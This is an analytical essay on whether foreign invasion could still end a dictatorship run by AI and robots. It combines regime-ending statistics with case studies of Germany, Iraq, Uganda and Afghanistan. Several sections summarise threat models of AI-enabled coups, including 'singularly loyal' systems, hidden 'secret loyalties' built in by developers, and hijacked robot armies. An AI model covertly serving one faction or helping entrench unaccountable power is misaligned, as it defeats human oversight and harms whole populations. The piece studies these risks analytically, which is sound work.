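# Foreign conquest as a check on dictatorships that no longer need their people's cooperation

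## Why outside armies matter to the question of permanent dictatorship

Most dictatorships end from within, when officers stage a coup, troops refuse to fire on mass protests, or the ruling party loses an election it expected to control. A few have ended because a foreign army defeated the regime's forces and took its seat of government, as in Germany in 1945, Uganda in 1979 and Iraq in 2003. Dictators have usually had more reason to worry about their own generals than about those of neighbouring countries.

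If machines run by artificial intelligence did the work of soldiers, police and officials, a ruler might no longer need the people whose refusal to cooperate brought down many earlier dictators. A foreign army can invade without the cooperation of anyone inside the country, so it might then be the largest remaining threat to his rule.

*Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that researches global problems and careers, says that even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely lasted more than a few decades, and that internal resistance, war or trouble over the succession tends to bring them down. The longer article it introduces, *Stable totalitarianism*, argues that a regime that wanted to last would have to eliminate external competition as well as resistance and political change at home. No totalitarian state has come close to doing so.

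### Ruler, regime and state

A regime is the set of formal and informal rules that decide who can rule and who has a say in policy, and it can outlast any one ruler. This is close to the definition that the political scientists Geddes, Wright and Frantz use in *New Data Set*, which covers 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries of more than a million people. They count informal rules because many dictatorships keep democratic institutions for show and choose their leaders outside them. The state is the territory, administration and armed forces that one regime takes over from another, so it can survive the end of a regime.

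Iran illustrates the differences between a leader, a regime and a state. A shah and then his son ruled from 1925 until revolutionaries overthrew the monarchy in 1979. The revolutionaries arrested most of the powerful people who had not fled, and clerics and Revolutionary Guard leaders took their places. This ended the regime, but the Iranian state continued. When Ruhollah Khomeini, the first supreme leader, died in 1989, Ali Khamenei succeeded him, and the rules about who could rise to power and who had influence did not change. Geddes and her co-authors therefore treat the Islamic Republic under both men as a single regime.

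A US-Israeli airstrike killed Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader since 1989, on 28 February 2026 (Al-Monitor, *Mojtaba Khamenei*, 2026), but the regime replaced him from its own ranks. His son Mojtaba became the third supreme leader a week later (Hafezi and McDowall, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability*, 2026). He had still not appeared in public by December, yet Azizi's *Tehran Games* (2026) described him as consolidating his power. He picked Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Revolutionary Guards in the 1980s, to run the national security council.

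Dictatorships often survive a change of leader even without bombing, so counting fallen dictators greatly overstates how many dictatorships have ended. Geddes and colleagues found that in the 65 years or so after the Second World War, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies led to a change of regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

### Why rulers need cooperation

A dictator needs other people to guard ministries, collect taxes and disperse crowds. He depends on domestic cooperation, meaning the obedience and work of soldiers, police, officials and citizens, any of whom can stall or refuse an order. Insider defection, in which people within the regime stop complying, has ended regimes in several ways.

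In a coup, part of the army or the elite uses or threatens force to take power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites figures showing more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. The plotters seldom need the whole army. A few battalions have been enough when they could keep other units from intervening, so success depends heavily on what everyone else expects. An officer who believes the coup has already succeeded has little reason to die opposing it, so plotters try to make their victory look inevitable.

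Soldiers and officials usually determine how a popular uprising ends. Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January 2011 after weeks of protest, and soldiers and civilians who had supported his rule then helped move the country toward democracy. A mutiny can also help bring down a ruler, even if the soldiers have no plan to take power. In Petrograd in February 1917, garrison troops ordered to suppress demonstrations joined them instead, and the tsar abdicated within days.

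The possibility of refusal also restrains rulers whose troops have never refused, because ordering soldiers to fire on a crowd is dangerous for a ruler if they may not obey. Davidson and colleagues call human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. That somewhat overstates its reliability, since enough people were willing to carry out the Holocaust and the Cambodian genocide. Still, an unreliable check is much better than none, and automation threatens it.

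### A regime that runs on machines

An automated regime is a hypothetical dictatorship in which AI systems and machines that obey a few people do most of the coercion and administration. The fullest case for taking the possibility seriously is the Davidson paper, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper is about seizing power, including in established democracies, but it notes that a sitting autocrat could use many of the same techniques to tighten his hold.

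They argue that rulers need people to fight, run the government and keep the economy going, and that this dependence spreads power through society whether or not a constitution does. AI systems could remove this dependence if they outperformed the best human experts and could control robots able to replace soldiers and manual labourers. A leader could have such systems made "singularly loyal", so that they obey him and not the law or the institution they serve. He would then no longer need to persuade people to cooperate, and they could not stop him by refusing. Strikes would not constrain him because machines could do the strikers' work. He could eventually discard the allies who had helped him to power. The dictatorship might also outlast him, since AI systems could go on pursuing his goals after his death.

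Davidson and his co-authors also explain how an army might acquire such machines despite the danger. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and so has a respectable reason to demand obedience. Designers may find it hard to specify when a weapon should refuse an order. And a government that fears losing a war may deploy the machines before checking their command structure.

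All of this is conditional. The paper offers scenarios and historical analogies, and says the AI it describes would need capabilities far beyond those of early 2025. AI has advanced quickly since then, but better software does not by itself supply machines that can patrol a town or repair a power line. A few battalions of robots might be enough for a coup, but a regime that wanted to stop depending on its population would need machines in every police station and most workplaces.

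Replacing soldiers with machines would not guarantee that the army was loyal to the dictator. The same paper warns of "secret loyalties", where a developer builds systems that appear to serve the state but actually serve him, and of attackers who hack a robot army and turn it against the state. A dictator who replaced a million soldiers who might defect would still have to trust whoever built, updated and secured the machines.

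Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) raise a different objection in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the April issue of the *Journal of Democracy*. They argue that AI prediction leaves autocrats with errors they cannot remove. A system that looks for future troublemakers estimates how risky each person is, and somebody has to decide what level of risk counts as dangerous. A low threshold flags innocent people and causes resentment, while a high one misses real opponents. They call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

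Their worked example is a population of a million that contains ten real threats. Take "99 percent accurate" to mean that the system judges 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else correctly. It will find nine or ten of the ten, and it will also flag about 10,000 harmless people:

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000

Only about one flagged person in a thousand is dangerous. The police can ignore the alerts, in which case the system is useless, or they can pursue thousands of innocent people and make new enemies.

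The paper's claim that no amount of computing power can change this arithmetic is too strong, because the result depends on the error rate. If the rate of false alarms fell from one in a hundred to one in a hundred thousand, the same population would produce about ten of them, which any police force could handle. The paper's other reasons for doubting that better AI will save the autocrat are harder to engineer away. People who know what the system looks for speak in code or leave their phones at home, so a model trained on last month's habits becomes less accurate. Officials also corrupt the data. During a run on rural banks in the Chinese province of Henan in 2022, local officials reportedly turned depositors' covid health codes red so that they could not travel to protest.

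False alarms hurt a present-day dictatorship because human analysts have to sort through them, and because the people it wrongs may stop cooperating. A regime that used machines for the sorting and the arresting, and did not need the labour of those it had angered, could survive a great many mistakes. It would also have replaced the officials who doctor the figures. The article is therefore persuasive against the idea of an all-seeing police state, but much less so against the idea of a regime that misses a lot and still cannot be removed.

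Anastasopoulos and Lian describe how Iran's AI-equipped street cameras failed to stop women from defying the dress code, and failed again in January 2026, when millions of people protested across all 31 provinces. The regime survived because armed men, including foreign Shia militias, were willing to use live ammunition, and the death toll may have exceeded thirty thousand. Rulers have long used foreign fighters to rely less on their own people, and robots would give them another way to do so.

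### The argument and its premises

Foreign intervention appears in the Forethought paper mostly in a footnote. Coup leaders who gained complete global dominance could lock in their control, the authors write there, but if they held only one state then external actors could prevent it. They add that treaties of non-interference might themselves become permanent. Spelled out in full, the thought that outsiders could do what insiders no longer can requires five premises:

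1. Foreign armies can end a regime though nobody inside it changes sides.
2. Automation closes the routes that run through insiders but leaves this one open.
3. Some outside state could win at a bearable cost.
4. Some such state would choose to act.
5. The result would end entrenched rule and not merely change its owner.

Conclusion: outside force is the main remaining vulnerability of an automated regime.

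The claim that foreign armies can overthrow a dictatorship without inside help looks like the safest of the five, and a single clear case would prove it possible. Clear cases are surprisingly hard to find, however, because invaders have so often had help from deserters, local rebels and garrisons that surrendered. If conquest, like the other routes, has usually depended on insiders defecting, automation would make all of them harder.

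The claim that automation removes threats from within but leaves the threat of invasion could be wrong about either. The few people in command could still quarrel, the ruler could die without an agreed heir, or somebody could steal control of the machines, and any of these might be a bigger threat than invasion. Invasion might also stop being a threat, since robots that never desert to a crowd would not desert to an invader either. Davidson and colleagues also consider a country so far ahead in AI that it dominates all the rest, which would leave no outside power to intervene.

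Foreign conquest can check a dictatorship only if the same state, or an alliance that acts as one, is both willing to invade and able to win without unacceptable losses. If a weak neighbour wants to invade but the only power strong enough to succeed does not, the regime is not under threat. Nuclear weapons make this condition harder to meet, because a regime that can destroy its attacker's cities may deter even a state that could easily defeat its army.

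The distinction between ruler, regime and state matters most for the last premise. More than half of the regime breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded were transitions from one autocracy to another, and they caution that foreign intervention that ends a dictatorship may not help bring about democracy. Past conquerors had to find people to run the country, but one who captured an automated state in working order would acquire its machinery of control and need the population's cooperation no more than the previous ruler did.

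Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that foreign armies would be the largest remaining danger to such a dictatorship, and that danger could still be very small. The average autocratic regime in the data of Geddes and her co-authors lasted about fourteen years, which corresponds to a roughly 7% risk of ending each year if the risk is constant. Suppose, using made-up figures, that foreign armies account for 0.2 percentage points of that risk and domestic events for the rest, and that automation cuts the domestic part to 0.1 points without changing the foreign part. Foreign armies' share of the total risk would rise from about 3% to two-thirds, but the total would fall to 0.3% a year, and the regime could expect to last for more than three centuries.

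## How often foreign force has ended regimes

Foreign armies have ended few dictatorships since the Second World War. Of the 223 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2010, foreign invasion ended between 7 and 17, while military coups ended 77. Foreign force accounted for a larger share in the preceding century and a half. All such figures depend heavily on whether one counts rulers or regimes, and on how large a part a foreign army must play for an overthrow to count as foreign.

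### Counting rulers

In *Catastrophic Success*, Downes (2023) collected cases of foreign-imposed regime change. He defines this as one state's government using force or threats to remove the effective leader of another state, which remains formally sovereign afterwards. According to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), he counted 120 cases between 1816 and 2008, or about one every nineteen months.

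He sorts the cases into three types. In some, the intervener replaces only the leader, as when British and Soviet troops invaded Iran in 1941 and the shah abdicated in favor of his son. In others, it also builds new institutions, as the Allies did in Japan after 1945. In the rest, it restores an earlier government, as Nigerian troops did in Sierra Leone in 1998 when they drove out a military junta and the elected president returned to office.

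A reviewer for ISSF, a forum that discusses research on international security, called the clear criteria of an earlier dataset by Downes and Jonathan Monten both its "great strength and principal weakness". The PRIO reviewer thought Downes could have been more selective about his cases. For the question of how dictatorships end, the definition is both too broad and too narrow. It includes cases in which the regime outlived its ruler. It also excludes cases in which a conqueror annexed the whole country, because no sovereign state remains, even though annexation ends the regime completely.

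Geddes and colleagues found that the average dictator lasted about seven years, half as long as the average regime. In monarchies, about 5% of rulers lost power each year and about 2% of regimes ended. In military dictatorships, the figures were 16 to 20% for leaders and about 13% for regimes. (The range reflects two sources on leaders, one of them the dataset behind Milan Svolik's book *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*.) Across leadership changes of every kind in autocracies, 45% also ended the regime. But a foreign army that has occupied the capital can dismantle a regime much more easily than most of the people who replace a dictator, so multiplying 120 by 45% would not be a sound way to estimate how many regimes foreigners have ended.

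### Counting regimes

Geddes and her co-authors recorded how each of the 280 autocratic regimes in their data ended, with foreign invasion as a separate category. *all_gwf_periods*, the documentation for a software package that includes their data, gives totals for the most common endings. Fifty-seven regimes were still in power at the end of 2010, and the other 223 had fallen. The last column below shows each total divided by the 4,587 country-years in the data. A country-year is one country under autocratic rule for one year.

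| How the regime ended | Regimes | Share of endings | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military coup | 77 | 35% | 1.7% |
| Opposition won an election | 59 | 26% | 1.3% |
| Popular uprising | 38 | 17% | 0.8% |
| Insurgency or civil war | 17 | 8% | 0.4% |
| Foreign invasion | 7 to 17 | 3 to 8% | 0.15 to 0.37% |
| Rule changes by insiders, and other endings | 15 to 25 | 7 to 11% | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| All endings | 223 | 100% | 4.9% |

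The documentation gives totals for the common ways regimes ended, and invasion is not among them. The smallest total is 17, for insurgencies, so invasion ended at most 17 regimes.

The lower figure comes from matching the regimes against a separate list. Marshall and Marshall (2016), in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2015*, name eight cases in which invading forces ousted a country's leadership: Czechoslovakia in 1968, Cambodia and Uganda in 1979, Panama in 1989, Haiti in 1994, Sierra Leone in 1998, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. In seven of these countries, an autocratic regime in the Geddes data ended in the same year. The exception is Czechoslovakia, where Soviet-led forces invaded to stop Alexander Dubček's reforms, but the communist regime stayed in power from 1948 until 1989.

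Ten endings by invasion would be a reasonable guess within this range, and would give a risk of about 0.22% a year:

10 ÷ 4,587 ≈ 0.0022

At that rate, an invader would end a given regime about once in 460 years. Counting seven endings gives a rate of once in 655 years, and counting seventeen gives once in 270. Coups ended regimes at a rate of once in 60 years.

An invader could end a regime well before the average wait of several centuries has passed. If the yearly risk r stayed constant and nothing else could end the regime, the chance that an invader would do so within a hundred years would be 1 − e^(−100r). This is about 14% if r is estimated from seven endings and 31% if it is estimated from seventeen. These risks are substantial for a ruler who hopes to found a permanent order, but most such regimes would survive the century.

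The overall risk of 4.9% a year is lower than the 7% one gets by treating fourteen years as the mean lifespan of an autocratic regime. Fourteen years is the median, and at a constant risk of 4.9% a year, half of all regimes would end in about that time. The overall figure is therefore fairly reliable. The invasion figure is much less reliable because it rests on only seven events. With the same true risk, chance could easily have produced three invasions or fourteen.

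### How coding changes the answer

It is hard to decide whether an overthrow was foreign. Marshall and Marshall require the invaders to take the lead, though local militias may fight beside them. They count Afghanistan in 2001 as an invasion, but describe American forces as giving crucial support to the rebels who ousted the Taliban. They count Libya and Ivory Coast in 2011 as rebel victories, although NATO aircraft backed the Libyan rebels and disabled the convoy in which Muammar Gaddafi was trying to escape, and French and UN forces supported the winning side in Ivory Coast. It is hard to see what principle separates Afghanistan from the other two cases.

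A stricter rule would count only conquests, in which a foreign army defeats the regime's forces and seizes its seat of government. That would exclude Haiti, where American troops landed unopposed and the military rulers resigned three weeks later, and arguably Afghanistan. Without both, five of the seven cases remain, or one conquest in about 920 years of autocratic rule.

Other choices about what to count would raise the number. The North Vietnamese army ended South Vietnam's regime when it took Saigon in 1975, but Marshall and Marshall include this neither among the invasions nor among the rebel victories. Grenada, which the United States invaded in 1983, is missing from both datasets because Marshall and Marshall list only countries that reached a population of more than 500,000, and the Geddes data cover only those above one million.

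Nazi Germany and imperial Japan are missing because both collapsed in 1945, and the data of Geddes and her co-authors begin in 1946. Anyone who relies on post-war data alone will leave out the two conquests most people would think of first.

A foreign military can also bring down a ruler without invading his country. General Galtieri, who led Argentina's military government, resigned in June 1982 after losing the Falklands War to Britain. Marshall and Marshall reasonably record this as a resignation over poor performance, since British troops never came near Buenos Aires. But Galtieri would probably not have resigned that month if Argentina had won. Such defeats endanger a government by turning officers and the public against it. An automated regime that no longer depended on either could survive losing a distant war, so counting such cases as foreign overthrows would exaggerate the threat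 that remains after automation.

Of the datasets, the Historical Regimes Data goes back furthest, covering more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and other territories between 1789 and 2016. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) introduced it in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution*. It has fourteen codes for how a regime ended, including one for loss in a war between states, one for any other kind of foreign intervention, and one for regimes that still exist.

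Researchers classify the Anglo-Soviet invasion of Iran in 1941 differently. Djuve and colleagues count it as the end of one regime and the CIA-backed coup of 1953 as the end of another. Geddes and her co-authors treat the monarchy as a single regime from 1925 to 1979, so they would not count the invasion as an ending even if their data went back that far. Svolik's data record a change of leader within one unbroken period of authoritarian rule. Under Downes's definition, the invasion was a foreign-imposed regime change because foreign troops forced out the ruler. The Geddes coding is the most useful for the narrower question of whether outsiders can end entrenched rule, because the monarchy outlasted the invasion by almost four decades.

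Djuve and her co-authors set a lower bar for what counts as a new regime, which affects both the total number of regime endings and the share caused by foreign force. For the countries and years that both datasets cover, their Historical Regimes Data have 925 regimes, while Geddes and colleagues count 487 autocratic regimes and democratic periods. Many of the additional endings are domestic. Haiti had twelve coups before the American occupation of 1915, and the Historical Regimes Data record each of them. If a researcher merged those coups into two or three regime changes, the occupation would make up a much larger share of Haiti's endings. The yearly risk that foreign force ends a regime is therefore a better guide than the share, because counting more coups does not affect it.

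Some regime endings fit two categories. Allied and Serbian forces occupied Montenegro late in the First World War, and in November 1918 an assembly there voted to join the new Kingdom of Serbs, Croats and Slovenes. Critics have long argued that the assembly did not represent enough of the population. Djuve and colleagues list a deliberate transition as the main cause, but they have a second variable that allows several causes, and they acknowledge the dispute in their notes.

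### Long quiet periods and sudden waves

Foreign force looks more important over the whole period since 1789 than in the post-war data. In Djuve and colleagues' chart of how regimes ended, defeat in war and other foreign intervention each rank above popular uprising. The chart gives no exact figures, but it shows that defeat in war ended more regimes than were still in existence in 2016. About 170 of the 197 territories were still in the data that year, so a rough estimate is that defeat ended at least 170 regimes, about a tenth of all that ended, not counting other foreign intervention.

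This figure covers democracies and colonies as well as dictatorships, so the share for dictatorships alone may differ. The democracies include the French Third Republic, which fell in 1940 after the German invasion. In the colonies, the regime that ended may itself have been a foreign government.

The risk has also varied widely between countries. Djuve and her co-authors record twelve regime endings in France since 1789, four of them caused by defeat in war. They record eight in Russia and attribute none mainly to foreign force, although Napoleon and Hitler both invaded it.

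Regime endings by war cluster in time, with peaks during the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic wars and around 1945, and smaller rises in the 1860s and 1870s and after the First World War. A general war can destroy a dozen governments in a few years, whereas a coup in Bolivia has little effect on the survival of Thailand's government. In most years between such wars, a dictator's risk of conquest was probably well below the long-run average.

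The post-war estimate of 0.15 to 0.37% a year comes from an unusually favourable period for rulers who feared invasion, because the years from 1946 to 2010 saw no war on the scale of the Napoleonic wars or the Second World War. A regime that expected to last for centuries would have to allow for another such war. If, to use invented figures, one came every hundred years and ended one regime in five, it would add 0.2 percentage points to the average yearly risk, roughly doubling it. It is uncertain whether great powers will fight such wars again, partly because several of them now have nuclear weapons.

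Djuve and colleagues found that poor countries were more prone to uprisings and that regimes between democracy and autocracy were more prone to coups, but neither condition strongly predicted which regimes were ended by war. This fits the idea that conquest is a danger separate from threats at home, and that a ruler does not escape it by making the country richer or suppressing opponents. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because endings by war are rare and bunched together.

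### Why the rate would change if other dangers disappeared

The invasion figure in the table above comes from dictatorships that also faced coups, uprisings and elections, so it may not match the risk that invasion would end an automated regime. Without those other dangers, the figure could rise or fall even if foreign armies stayed just as strong.

One reason is that domestic opponents may remove rulers whom foreigners would otherwise have attacked. According to *Military Rule* (2014), an article in the *Annual Review of Political Science*, insurgents, popular uprisings and invaders oust military strongmen more often than they oust civilian dictators or officers who rule as a group. In the Geddes data, personalist regimes, in which one man controls policy and appointments, and military regimes typically lasted only eight years. Many of these rulers may have fallen before their neighbours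 decided to attack.

A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Imagine equal numbers of reckless regimes, which face a 0.6% yearly risk of invasion and last eight years on average, and cautious ones, which face a 0.1% risk and last 24 years. The cautious regimes supply three-quarters of the country-years, so a researcher would observe an average risk of about 0.23%:

(8 × 0.6% + 24 × 0.1%) ÷ 32 ≈ 0.23%

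If automation removed every domestic threat, reckless regimes would last as long as cautious ones unless invaders ended them, and the average risk would start at 0.35%. No individual regime would be more likely to be invaded than before. Over the following centuries, the average would fall gradually towards 0.1% as invaders eliminated the reckless regimes and left the cautious ones.

A ruler with nothing to fear at home might provoke fewer invasions, because he would have less reason to start wars. Several studies have found that dictators who fear punishment after losing office are more likely to start them. The fear is reasonable, since Geddes and colleagues report that 69% of personalist dictators went into exile or prison or died soon after their removal, compared with 37% of leaders in dominant-party regimes. They also suggest that a ruler who faces insurgents or mass protests may attack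 a neighbour to rally support. But a ruler with nothing to fear at home would also have no generals who could refuse to fight a foolish war, and it is not obvious which effect would be larger.

Foreign governments would also adjust. A hostile state can often wait for a dictatorship to collapse, and with a yearly risk of almost 5%, the wait may be fairly short. If collapse became unlikely, the state would have less reason to wait and more reason to invade. The United States carried out or led four of the eight invasions that Marshall and Marshall list, so a change in US policy alone could shift the worldwide rate considerably. But if past invaders won largely because they had help from inside, the historical rate is too high for a regime whose forces cannot desert.

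## How far five conquests depended on people inside the country

Of five well-known conquests, the defeat of Nazi Germany in 1945 shows most clearly that a foreign army can win without help from people inside the country. Most of Iraq's army deserted in 2003, but the invaders would almost certainly have won anyway, and the same is probably true of Uganda in 1979. In Afghanistan in 2001, the United States relied on Afghan allies for most of the ground fighting. Japan surrendered in 1945 before anyone had invaded its main islands, so nobody knows what it would have taken to conquer them.

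### A test of independence

A conquest did not depend on insiders if the regime would have fallen even if every soldier and official had stayed loyal and kept fighting. This test assumes that nobody deserts, mutinies or surrenders while he can still resist. The defenders keep their real weapons, training and generals, so loyal troops with obsolete tanks may still lose quickly.

The invader's response is harder to judge. A government that expects the defenders to run will send a smaller army than one that expects a hard fight. Faced with determined resistance, the invader might have sent reinforcements, or might have decided the war was not worth the losses. The test therefore has to cover the losses the invader would have accepted as well as the forces it had.

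People inside the country have helped invaders in three ways. Local allies, such as rebels and returning exiles, fight beside the invading army. Defending troops desert, mutiny or refuse to fight. The country's leaders may also surrender, which ends the war only if their forces obey. Local allies were usually enemies of the regime long before the invasion, so they would have been there even if all the regime's soldiers had stayed loyal.

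In the table, help counts as necessary if, without it, the invader could not have won with losses and spending it would have accepted. Otherwise, the help only reduced the losses and spending needed to win.

| Conquest | Local allies | Collapse of the defending troops | Decision to surrender | Would the regime have fallen anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1945 | Negligible | Late and partial; made victory cheaper | Came after Berlin fell; made victory cheaper | Yes |
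| Iraq, 2003 | Kurds in the north; made victory cheaper | Almost total; made victory cheaper | None | Almost certainly |
| Uganda, 1979 | About 2,000 exiles; made victory cheaper | Widespread; probably made victory cheaper | None | Probably |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | Necessary to the campaign as fought | Widespread from November; possibly necessary to that campaign | Local surrenders only | Probably, but only to a much larger American force |
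| Japan, 1945 | None | None before the surrender | Possibly necessary | Probably, if the Americans had accepted the losses |

### Germany: an army that kept fighting

German officers tried to overthrow Hitler on 20 July 1944. Colonel Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb under a table at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia, and his fellow plotters tried to take control of Berlin with emergency orders the army had prepared to put down unrest. The explosion only wounded Hitler. Once officers in Berlin heard that he was alive, most of them refused to follow the plotters, and the coup was over by midnight.

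The war in Europe went on for more than nine months. More than a million German soldiers died in 1945 alone, when the outcome was hardly in doubt. In mid-April, about 2.5 million Soviet and Polish troops began the final attack towards Berlin, and about 80,000 of them died in just over three weeks. Hitler killed himself on 30 April, the city's garrison surrendered on 2 May, and the high command signed an unconditional surrender on 7 May.

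Even then, a group calling itself a German government remained. Admiral Karl Dönitz, whom Hitler had named as his successor, presided over a cabinet in Flensburg, near the Danish border, until British troops arrested its members on 23 May. On 5 June, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France took over supreme authority in Germany. The Allied Powers' *Declaration Regarding the Defeat of Germany and the Assumption of Supreme Authority* gave as a reason that Germany had no central government capable of taking responsibility for the country.

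Some German units gave up early. In April 1945, American armies encircled the Ruhr industrial region, and more than 300,000 soldiers there surrendered. Many Germans were more willing to surrender to the Western Allies than to the Red Army. If they had all fought to the end, the war would have lasted longer and killed more people on both sides. But the Allies already held much of the country, and the German army was running out of fuel. The Allies probably would not have stopped, either. They had demanded unconditional surrender since January 1943, and the Soviet Union had already lost millions of soldiers.

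So a foreign army can end a regime whose forces mostly stay loyal. But it took the combined armies of the other great powers, and a dictator who faced only one of them might have survived.

### Iraq: an army that went home

The invasion of Iraq began on 19 March 2003. About 145,000 American and British troops faced more than 350,000 defenders with over 2,200 tanks. Baghdad fell after 20 days, and by 9 April Saddam Hussein and his government had lost control of their forces. Stephen Hosmer's *Why the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion Was So Weak* (2007) examines the collapse. He wrote it for RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, and relied mainly on what senior Iraqi officers and officials said in interviews and interrogations.

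Hosmer found that most Iraqi soldiers deserted before American ground troops reached them. The invaders took only about 7,000 prisoners, compared with more than 85,000 in the Gulf War of 1991, because soldiers changed into civilian clothes and walked home. When the fighting ended, no organised Iraqi unit was left. General Hamdani, who commanded a corps of the better-equipped Republican Guard, guessed that 15% of Iraqi forces had fought, which Hosmer thinks is much too high. By the end of April, 109 Americans had been killed in action.

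Soldiers left because they expected to lose to the Americans and saw little reason to die for Saddam. Air strikes frightened many into abandoning their tanks and artillery. Fear of punishment had kept them in the ranks before the war, but it faded once they thought those who would punish them were about to lose power. Many officers helped their men leave. As in a coup, the belief that one side would win helped it win.

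The few Iraqi units that did attack are the best evidence of what would have happened if the rest had stayed. On the night of 3 April, Hamdani, a corps commander, sent troops against an American bridgehead on the Euphrates, south-west of Baghdad. His armoured force had about 15 tanks and 30 to 40 armoured personnel carriers. A single American tank company, supported by artillery and aircraft, destroyed it by half past five in the morning without losing a soldier. Hamdani himself ended up fighting with a machine gun. The Iraqis had too little night-vision equipment to see what was firing at them.

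Hosmer writes that Saddam could have made the invasion harder by mining the roads, destroying bridges, flooding likely routes and putting his best divisions inside Baghdad. He concludes that this would have made the war longer and more costly, but that neither these measures nor better fighting would have saved the regime. The former Iraqi defence minister told American investigators much the same.

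Defeated officers have an obvious reason to say defeat was inevitable, and the test involves a harsher case than Hosmer seems to have had in mind. If all 350,000 soldiers had fought on, many of them in a city of five million people, thousands of Americans might have died, and an invasion force of 145,000 might not have been enough.

But the force was that small partly because its planners assumed that the Iraqi army would not resist. An earlier American plan had called for about 300,000 troops, and the United States could have sent them if it had expected the Iraqi army to stay loyal. It later lost more than 4,000 soldiers while occupying the country, which suggests that losses of that size would not have stopped the invasion, though governments may find it harder to abandon a country they already occupy than to call off an attack. Kurdish fighters helped American special forces in the north,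 but the columns that took Baghdad came from Kuwait and had no comparable ally.

Saddam's fear of his own officers also helped the invaders. He practised coup-proofing, the use of measures such as purges, rival forces and promotion for loyalty to keep an army from overthrowing its ruler. He gave important commands to relatives and members of his clan, many of them barely competent. He divided his forces into rival organisations with separate chains of command, and barred the regular army and the Republican Guard from stationing units inside Baghdad. These precautions made sense against a coup, but they left the capital's defence largely to lightly armed militias and the Special Republican Guard, which Saddam trusted more.

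His subordinates were also afraid to give him bad news. On 2 April, as American troops approached from the south, he decided their advance was a deception and ordered divisions to move north of the city to meet an attack from Jordan that never came.

The test changes only whether soldiers stay and fight, so it leaves these handicaps in place. This makes Saddam's regime look easier to conquer than an equally well-armed regime whose ruler had no reason to fear his generals.

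### Uganda: an army that Libyans had to rescue

Idi Amin took power in Uganda in a 1971 coup. In October 1978, his troops invaded a strip of north-western Tanzania. The Tanzanians drove them out and, in January 1979, crossed into Uganda. At Mutukula, the first town they attacked, the garrison fled, and the Tanzanians lost three men.

Amin's army of about 20,000 was already disintegrating, with some units mutinying and others abandoning their positions. The Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi sent about 4,500 troops to save Amin, and several hundred Palestinian fighters joined them. These foreigners had no part in Ugandan army politics, and they kept fighting when many of Amin's own men would not.

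The largest battle took place at Lukaya, on the road to Kampala, on 10 and 11 March. About 1,000 Libyans and perhaps 2,000 Ugandans fought for Amin, with 18 tanks, against some 7,000 Tanzanians and Ugandan exiles. Libyan rocket fire panicked an inexperienced Tanzanian brigade on the first day, but a second brigade counterattacked from the flank the next morning. About 400 soldiers on Amin's side died, and fewer than ten on the other. In early April, the Tanzanians killed more than 300 Libyans while capturing Entebbe and its airport, which Libya had been using to fly in troops. Kampala fell on 10 and 11 April. Amin fled, and Tanzanian troops reached the last parts of the country in June.

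The Libyan intervention suggests that more determined defenders would have slowed the Tanzanians without stopping them. It is a fairly weak test, because many of the Libyans were poorly trained militiamen who did not know the country, and 20,000 loyal Ugandans might have done better. They would still have faced a much larger force. Tanzania mobilised about 150,000 troops, though not all of them entered Uganda. The roughly 2,000 exiles who fought beside the Tanzanians contributed more to forming a new government than to winning battles.

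It is harder to judge how much Tanzania would have been willing to lose. About 370 Tanzanian soldiers died in the war, and a loyal Ugandan army would have killed many more. Tanzania was poor, and its president, Julius Nyerere, had at first hoped that exiles and a popular uprising would overthrow Amin. He might have stopped short of Kampala if every town on the way had resisted.

### Afghanistan: whether defections caused the collapse

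The United States had no plan for war in Afghanistan when it was attacked on 11 September 2001. *Toppling the Taliban* (Perry and Kassing, 2016) describes how the Department of Defense produced one in less than 30 days. The plan combined American special forces and aircraft with Afghan fighters, most importantly those of the Northern Alliance, a coalition of warlords that had been fighting the Taliban for years but held only 10 to 15% of the country. The Taliban and their foreign supporters had some 40,000 to 50,000 troops.

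American aircraft began bombing on 7 October. Small teams of special forces joined the Afghan commanders and directed bombs onto Taliban positions. The Northern Alliance took Mazar-e-Sharif on 10 November and Kabul three days later. In the south, other Afghan militias advanced on Kandahar, and Taliban rule ended when its leader, Mullah Omar, fled the city on the night of 6 December.

One reading is that the Taliban regime mostly collapsed from within. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified American documents, describes a "cascade of Taliban surrenders" in the second week of November, when all the major cities except Kandahar fell. Harnden writes in an excerpt from *First Casualty* that CIA officers working with the Afghans had to expect false surrenders and changes of side. The Washington Post reported that one CIA team handed out $100 bills, while members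 of President Bush's war cabinet privately worried that the strategy would fail.

The military analyst Stephen Biddle (2002), in *Afghanistan and the Future of Warfare*, disagrees. After interviewing 46 American participants, he concluded that the defections were "effects, not causes" of the Taliban's defeat. He regards the battle at the hamlet of Bai Beche on 5 November as decisive in the north. The Taliban had sent all their available reserves there, so when cavalry under the warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum broke through, nobody was left to form a new line. Special forces commanders in the area had seen few if any defections before that day. The large defections came later, at Mazar-e-Sharif and at Konduz, where about 5,000 men surrendered on 26 November after a siege.

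Biddle's chronology is good evidence that defections did not win the battle of Bai Beche. It is weaker evidence that the regime would have fallen without them, because defections that result from one defeat can help cause the next. Kabul fell without a fight. If every Taliban soldier had stayed loyal, the Northern Alliance would have had to fight for Kabul and every other large town, against more defenders than it actually faced after Bai Beche.

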